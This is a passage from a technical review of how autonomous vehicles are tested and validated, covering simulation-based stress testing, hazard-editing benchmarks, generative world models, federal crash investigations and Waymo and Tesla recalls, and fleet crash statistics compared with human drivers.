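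One version of the method trained the network only on runs that followed the network's current strategy. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, probably because the network concentrated on crashes it could already cause. The researchers solved this by generating the training runs with a separate, fixed strategy.

They varied only the traffic and the road layout, so the speed-up applies to dangerous behaviour by other drivers and not to objects that a camera fails to recognise. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations* comes closer to testing perception by applying importance sampling to a statistical model of the detector's errors. The simulated detector misses objects more often than the real one, and the importance weights correct for this. But if the error model comes from ordinary driving, it will be least reliable for objects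 the detector has rarely encountered.

A related method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to find the most likely near-collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. He also developed a version that finds cases where one system fails and another doesn't, which is useful for checking a software update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tended to produce crashes no driver could have avoided and to repeatedly find the same type. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced more variety. Finding a failure doesn't reveal the overall failure rate. Estimating that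 rate often requires a test that covers several separate types of failure, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) explains.

### Hazards edited into real scenes

ExceptionDrive, the benchmark on which planners usually drove into the hazards, changes only the image. Luo and colleagues started with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of ordinary city driving, and 21 types of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model selected 3,446 suitable combinations of scene and hazard and wrote instructions for an image editor. After a quality check, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. The researchers inspected 168 of these themselves and accepted 163. The full collection has 12,440 pairs, but the tests used only the 3,181.

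Each planner received both versions of a scene with the same navigation command and the same record of the car's recent movement, so any systematic change in its planned path must come from the edit. The clearance score is zero if the path enters the hazard area. Otherwise it is the distance to the hazard as a share of the required distance, up to 100 per cent.

| Planner | Path enters hazard area | Clearance score | Average change in path |
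|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

All seven planners changed their paths, mostly along the road rather than sideways, as a car would if it slowed down or sped up. When ST-P3 avoided a hazard, it nearly always left enough room. OmniDrive left only 57 per cent of the required distance on average.

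A changed path doesn't prove that a planner recognised the hazard, since traces of the editing could also have changed the path. Inserting harmless objects of the same size would test this. Knowing how often the planners' original paths crossed the same areas would show how many hazards they avoided because of the edit.

The record of the car's recent movement probably makes the planners look worse. It comes from a drive with no hazard, so it suggests a clear road, whereas in Waymo's long-tail dataset it may reveal the hazard. Approaching as if the road were clear is realistic when a pedestrian suddenly steps out, but less so when a blocked lane would have been visible for several seconds. Like Waymo's test, this one scores a single plan without having a car follow it.

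In a separate experiment, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose among five responses, such as stopping or yielding, and picked an acceptable one in 51.9 per cent of cases. This rose to 70.7 per cent when another model first described the hazard from the same image. The images therefore contained the information needed to avoid at least some of the errors.

*SafeGen* (2026) does something similar with video, inserting dangerous pedestrians and cyclists into uneventful recordings.

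### Generated worlds

Some simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions so that the car under test can take a different path. The images deteriorate if the car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there. A generative world model avoids this problem by inventing the missing parts. It is a network trained on large amounts of video to predict the next frames from the scene so far and the car's actions.

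*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how such a model works in a closed loop. The driving system chooses an action, and the simulator updates the positions of the car and everything around it. The simulator sends these positions to the world model as a map with a box for each road user, and a text prompt sets the weather and light. The world model generates the next camera frames, and the driving system responds to them. The one-camera version produces 68 frames a second on a single high-end chip. Because the boxes specify where each object should be, a tester can check whether a detector finds it.

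Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and can therefore draw on video of things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, which closely resembles the Halloween scene. The model also generates lidar data and can convert dashcam videos into simulations. Waymo's announcement presents demonstrations but does not compare failures in generated scenes with failures on the road. The lidar data may be the hardest part to verify, because there are plenty of videos of inflatable costumes but probably very few lidar recordings of them.

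World models can also make dangerous scenes look safe. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos of 100 real crashes. Each model received a frame from about half a second before the collision and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In the other generated videos, the car often slowed or stopped instead of following the given path, or the other vehicle kept its distance or vanished. The researchers attribute this to training data in which nearly every dangerous moment ends safely.

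They then trained a model on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident videos, and it generated 86 of the 100 collisions. It also generated false collisions in 8 per cent of uneventful clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2 per cent for the other two models. On nuScenes, no model's false-collision rate exceeded 1 per cent. The new model was also better at choosing between driving on and braking for a dummy that crossed in front of a real van. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose braking every time, whereas Vista did so 30 per cent of the time. The test was small, with six crossings and five decisions in each.

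Even the improved model would be unreliable for counting crashes. With a false-collision rate of 1 per cent, 100,000 uneventful clips would produce about 1,000 false collisions, far more than a competent driver would cause. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds that generated failures may be duplicates or physically unrealistic, and recommends checking whether each scene matches the tester's request before counting it as evidence.

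### How well simulated failures match real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Simulators give false confidence when they are too benign and false alarms when they have faults of their own. The review cites earlier work which found that different simulators can give different results for the same system, and that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to a physical vehicle. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one type of measurement, such as image quality together with driving behaviour.

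*AETHER* (2026) measured one source of false alarms. Many simulators replay the recorded movements of other traffic, so if the tested car drives more slowly than the car in the recording did, the car behind may run into it. In 656 pairs of runs with four planners, letting the traffic react reduced collisions that weren't the tested car's fault by 28 per 100 runs and hardly changed the number that were. Nearly all the collisions that weren't its fault had been rear-end crashes, and hard braking by the tested car preceded only 6 per cent of them.

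Agreement can be very close on ordinary driving. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives. The correlation ρ between real and simulated closest distances to another vehicle was 0.995. They used this to improve the real average. If the simulated versions of the real drives have larger gaps than simulated drives in general, the real sample was probably a little too favourable, and the method adjusts for that. With $n$ real drives and $k$ additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction

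$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2 .$$

With 781 simulated drives added, 138 real drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives without simulation. That is a reduction of 83 per cent in real drives, close to the 84 per cent the formula gives. When the researchers applied the method to a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator was almost no help.

This approach is attractive because it measures how closely the simulator matches reality instead of assuming that it does. But it needs real examples of what it measures, and Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it covers averages and not rare extremes. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, nobody can use them to calculate how well simulated crashes match real ones. A close match on distances is also weak evidence that a generated costume causes the same detector errors as a real one.

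Sceptics of simulation object that its sensor data are imperfect and that it contains only hazards somebody has imagined. Editing real images partly answers the first objection. The street, light and traffic in ExceptionDrive are real, unlike the artificial textures that *SafeGen* criticises in older simulators, but the hazard the detector has to recognise is still synthetic. Developers could measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality by recreating real perception failures in the simulator and counting how many recur, then staging simulated failures on a track.

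Data from real crashes partly addresses the second objection, because it includes events no tester would have thought of. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates crashes whose types occur in nearly the same proportions as in real crash data, which helps provide the frequencies that importance sampling needs. But crash databases mostly record the mistakes of human drivers, who would be unlikely to miss a pedestrian because of reflective strips. Examples of failures peculiar to machines have to come from the records of automated cars.

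## Crash investigations and safety recalls

Two federal agencies publish most of the detailed records of automated cars' failures in the United States. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, investigates possible defects and oversees safety recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. A defect case at NHTSA usually begins as a preliminary evaluation. If the evidence supports the concern, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis and may then press for a recall. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

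The manufacturer writes the recall report, so the account comes from people who know the software but have an interest in how serious the defect appears. NHTSA writes the summaries of its own investigations but relies heavily on the manufacturer's data.

### Two early crashes

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S whose driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) without braking, and the driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. In 2017 the NTSB gave a broader explanation, that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path. If so, the system might also have missed a dark trailer. Tesla gave radar a larger role in an update later in 2016, but in March 2019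 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

The second case is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The safety driver was looking at a phone. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her previous positions with each switch, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms.

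Uber removed the delay and modified the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. It sold its self-driving division in 2020, before offering a driverless service, so there is little evidence from the road about how well these changes worked.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD was in use and conditions such as glare or airborne dust impaired the cameras. About 2.4 million cars have the system.

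Glare, fog and dust are hard for a camera to handle, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a later letter to Tesla, calls them "relatively common". They coincide less often with a hazard ahead and a driver who doesn't react in time.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

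Perception failed, and so did the safeguard meant to detect that failure. The two failures are unlikely to be independent, since a camera-only car has to assess the quality of its images largely from the images themselves. If the software classifies a dusty road as an empty one, it has no basis for issuing a warning.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

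Tesla said in April 2025 that a new technique, direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. The agency is also asking about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its chime. The change may have weakened the safeguard because a driver who has stopped watching the road is more likely to miss a silent alert, though drivers may find the new alert less annoying.

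NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. In a letter of 2 July, the agency asked Tesla for test results in fog, smoke and glare, the number of such scenes in its training data, and material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply. As of the letter, the agency was still investigating and had not established a defect.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods.

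The letter also asks whether several of Tesla's public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concludes that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The nine crashes are evidence against that conclusion, because a fleet of this size must drive in low sun and fog every day, and those miles hadn't removed the weakness.

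### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child two blocks from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, also mentions a crossing guard, other children and several more double-parked vehicles nearby.

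The document does not describe what the car detected or when. NHTSA mostly asks whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact. That focus makes sense because a detector cannot find a child who is completely hidden. The available clues that a child might appear were the school, the time of day and the parked vehicles. If the car drove too fast for those conditions, it either missed the clues or gave them too little weight, and only its internal records could show which.

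NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations. Neither agency had announced a remedy by late November, when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentioned the investigations.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says its cars may slow but not stop when they detect such a flood on faster roads.

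On this account, the system perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. Perception and response errors are hard to separate here, though, because cameras and lidar mainly detect the surface of muddy water and provide little information about its depth. The car lacked a rule to stop when it couldn't determine whether the road was passable.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related limits and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions limited where and when the cars could drive but did not change how they responded to a flood. The recall report, dated 6 May, describes the final remedy as still in development, and NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report once the remedy was ready.

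### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into roadworks on freeways. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, all after driving past signs for a closed entry ramp that they had not recognised. Waymo restricted freeway driving, took steps to make its cars more aware of closures, and then lifted the restrictions.

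On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Fixing a failure to recognise the cones would require better perception, whereas a car that recognises them but treats them as less important than, say, a slow vehicle in its own lane would need different priorities.

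The remedy addressed both. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let its remote staff help more.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. This was the second attempt at a fix, and the three incidents on 9 November, in lanes marked with cones, happened after it.

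Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives a conflicting date, 5 November, for the entry of three cars into a closure on Route 101. One of the dates may be wrong, or the two accounts may describe different groups of three cars, in which case the first group would be among the eight earlier incidents. The discrepancy affects what California's regulator was reacting to, but the recall documents place three entries after the update either way.

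The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Besides the construction zones, the department pointed to a car that had tried to pass highway police while they were deliberately slowing traffic. Few drivers ever encounter such a rolling roadblock. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban remains until Waymo corrects the problems, and Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

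Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November without a final remedy. It says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would normally assume that an officer's signal still applies when a van passes in front of the officer. The car seems to have needed to see the officer to keep following the signal, much as a tracker can lose a pedestrian who walks behind a parked vehicle. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

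### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident that prompted the first investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* places this in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. Waymo's recall report gives the same date for the first known event, so this is probably the same incident.

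In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have long had a feature that stops them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to let the bus through. In these cases the car had already detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop.

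Waymo noticed an increase in such events in October. It installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The schools' figures are higher because they count something else. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, had documented 19 incidents by the time of the recall and 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds six incidents in Atlanta. The Austin district complained that five of its first 19 incidents happened after Waymo had reassured it about the software in a letter of 5 November. But the correction did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version.

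An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is more informative because every car had the correction by then. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear daylight. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

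The car's software apparently had low confidence in its interpretation of a bus with flashing lights in good weather, and the person who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty got it wrong. Unlike the failure in the recall, this one was not caused by the car making way for the bus, so correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency reported that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Austin's figures show that at least 14 of the 23 incidents happened by 5 November, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents from later months or other cities. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not made its total public and that Waymo says it has received no citations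 since March.

### How many cars the recalls covered

The number of vehicles differs between documents, mainly because Waymo's fleet was growing and the recalls covered different parts of it.

| Case | Date of the document | Vehicles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, first investigation | October 2025 | about 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for fifth-generation cars |
| School buses, recall | December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars with the affected software |
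| Child in Santa Monica | January 2026 | about 3,067 | NHTSA's estimate for fifth-generation cars |
| Floodwater | May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless cars |
| Construction zones | July 2026 (latest version) | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
| School buses, recall query | November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars whose remedy NHTSA is examining |
| Closed lanes; traffic control by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 for each recall | Apparently the whole driverless fleet |

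The estimate of 2,000 comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and Waymo's own count replaced it within two months. The recall query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall under review, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some of them. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is for the earlier construction-zone recall and was probably cited by mistake.

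The rows can't be added together, since most of the cars appear in several of them. A large recall also doesn't mean that many cars failed. In the construction-zone report, Waymo estimates that 100 per cent of the 3,871 cars had the defect, because they all ran the same software. It lists 13 entries into construction zones but also refers to other events.

### When the car detects the hazard and still fails

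Better detection would address only some of these failures. It would help with the signs in Phoenix and with vehicles hidden by glare. It would have done little in the flooded-road case, where the car had already detected the water, or for the cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again. Herzberg's death is a mixed case because the sensors registered her in time, but the system then made errors in classification, tracking, prediction and finally braking.

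Two of Waymo's recalls involved uncommon scenes where two rules applied and the software ranked them wrongly. In one, the car had to avoid holding up a bus but also stay put while the bus loaded children, and in the other it had to avoid hazards in its lane but also stay out of lanes closed by cones. Each rule is sensible and probably works well by itself. A detection benchmark would not reveal this problem, since the car could detect every bus and cone and still drive badly.

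These explanations rely on Waymo's description of its own software, and outsiders can rarely check them. In its letter about the school buses, NHTSA asked for the evidence needed to do so: video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with further views of perception and planning where the video didn't explain the car's behaviour. Companies can ask the agency to keep such material confidential, so the public may never see it.

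### Why the fixes were only partial

A recall describes an outcome, such as passing a stopped school bus, that several different faults can cause. Waymo fixed one of these faults in November 2025, but the January incident resulted from an uncertain classification and an employee's mistake. The closed-lane problem may be similar. A car can miss a ramp sign, misjudge a row of cones or give the cones too little priority, and fixing one of these faults would not necessarily help with the others.

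To find out whether a repair will prevent new failures, a developer would have to test it on the recorded failures and on many new situations that could lead to the same outcome. Waymo's school-bus report mentions "successful validation" before the correction went out but gives no details of the tests. The later incidents suggest that the tests didn't cover enough of the ways the system could fail.

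Restricting the operating domain is more dependable. A car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo could impose its flood restrictions on every car within a day. But restrictions shrink the service, and the underlying weakness remains when they end. Waymo lifted its first freeway restrictions between 19 April and 18 May and its second from 25 June, and its cars entered closed lanes after both were lifted.

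Failures can recur even when a repair has helped. The June software may have prevented many entries that nobody counted. The number of cars also grew from 3,871 to 4,488 between the two freeway recalls (although the second figure includes sixth-generation cars), and more freeway driving would bring more encounters with roadworks.

### One fault in many cars

Of the 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo lists for April and May, 12 happened on two days. Correlated failure would produce this kind of clustering. The cars ran the same software, and several probably came to the same closure, so if the first car misread it, the next was likely to misread it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at a confusing closure, but they differ in eyesight, experience and attention, so most of them get through.

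Twelve entries on two days may come from only two or three layouts, so they are weaker evidence about the variety of dangerous closures than 12 entries at 12 unrelated sites would be. Clustered entries are also more dangerous for the people at the site, since a road worker who has just jumped out of the way of one car may soon face another.

Shared software also makes faults quicker to correct. Once Waymo understood the school-bus fault, it could correct more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. The harm from a shared fault depends largely on how soon the company notices it. The seven entries in the Bay Area all happened on 18 May, and Waymo's safety committee met the next day. A system that alerted the fleet after the first entry might have prevented some of the other six.

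### Faults that arrive with an update

The school-bus fault is the clearest example of a repair or improvement that causes a new failure. Waymo had changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, presumably to improve the predictions. The feature for priority vehicles hadn't changed, but it used the new predictions, and the two together produced behaviour that neither had shown before. The first known incident came within days of the release reaching most of the fleet.

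An average test score can easily hide a side effect that occurs only in rare scenes. School buses with their stop arms out appear only at certain hours on school days. A release in late August, at the start of the school year, gave the fleet little time to encounter them before wide deployment.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks what the company has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of real hazards the system missed. Making a detector less sensitive usually means that it misses more hazards. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to prevent false alarms.

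Software updates also limit what past driving can show about the current version. Miles driven before August 2025 without passing a school bus are weak evidence of how the next version behaves, at least in that kind of scene.

### What case reports leave out

A case report shows that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many times the system encountered the same situation. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off. Neither figure appears in the public summaries.

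The finding that most school-bus incidents came after the remedy does not show whether the remedy reduced their rate. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the correction was complete, and 30 in the following year, which contains about nine months of school. Most incidents would have come after the remedy, but the number per school month would have fallen by two-thirds, from 10 to about 3.3. If the fleet also met more school buses each month as it grew, the rate per encounter would have fallen further. The real numbers could also show no improvement.

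Whether a failure is recorded depends partly on who is watching. Austin's buses film the vehicles that pass them, and a district without cameras would have documented fewer incidents even if the cars had behaved the same way. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta. The Tesla crashes include only cases in which the driver's supervision also failed.

Crash investigations and recall reports include almost none of the failures that a system avoided. No recall report lists the school buses for which a Waymo car waited correctly, or the closed lanes it stayed out of. Comparisons with human drivers also lack data. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and only the sixth, a Waymo car, led to a federal investigation. Waymo says its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses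 before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

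## Fleet statistics and the estimation of unseen failures

Fleet statistics divide failures by miles driven, which gives the failure rate that recall reports leave out. A long fleet record without a certain failure also limits how common that failure can be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash, and each mile carries the same small, independent probability $p$ of one. The chance of this clean record is

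$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} .$$

The zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 , \qquad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a car has met 300 people in full-body costumes and detected them all, it could still miss as many as 1 in 100 (3/300). This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. The 3 rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

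*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the rule of three to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3.00/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 US rate, about 1.2 according to NHTSA, the fleet would need 250 million miles.

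Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count of $k$ deaths is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so knowing the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Software engineers had met the same problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the bound above, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340 years for 1,000 computers running at once. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities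 gives a tiny number, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing that assumption would take about as long as testing the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian reasoning. Imagine somebody who starts out regarding every failure rate λ as equally plausible and then watches a system run for a time $t$ without failing. Their belief about λ becomes the density $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability that the system survives a further time $s$ is

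$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t} e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s} .$$

For $s = t$ this is one half. After a clean record of 250 million miles, the chance that the next 250 million will also be clean is therefore only 50%, unless there is other evidence that the system is safe.

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 deaths per 10 million hours, which is 300 times the aircraft target of one in a billion hours. A large fleet can cover the necessary distance, as Waymo's now has.

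### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company calls these rider-only miles, although some of the cars were empty. It compares them with human driving in the same five areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
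| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 8.8, would be 85 per cent below the benchmark. The crash rate covers every kind of scene the cars met, including kinds that nobody has named, so it is strong evidence that the long tail as a whole didn't cause serious crashes on these streets at anything near the human rate.

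The comparison depends on the benchmark, which Waymo builds from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Only the second rate is comparable with that of a fleet whose cars mostly collide with road users outside the fleet.

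Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. If area $a$ has a human crash rate $r_a$ and accounts for a share $w_a$ of Waymo's miles, the benchmark is

$$B = \sum_a w_a r_a .$$

Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the human benchmark is 4.8, so adjusting for where the fleet drives can change the comparison a great deal.

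Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32 per cent that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, though people probably fail to report some of those too, so those comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage. The human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

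### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the reports that companies operating automated cars must send to NHTSA and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. It then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, for example when the arm of a parking gate touched a car.

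Most of the remaining 736 incidents were trivial. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scrape, whereas human drivers often don't. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent and kept both groups. Their answers are subjective but consistent with recorded police involvement, which appears in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases.

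This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes with injuries it is 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

The results match closely even though the two sources disagree about the human rate. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the Institute averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets its cars use. If Waymo's benchmark were replaced with the Institute's rate, corrected for unreported crashes, the San Francisco reduction would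 fall from 90 per cent to about 64 per cent.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles, so fewer people could get hurt. This can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it.

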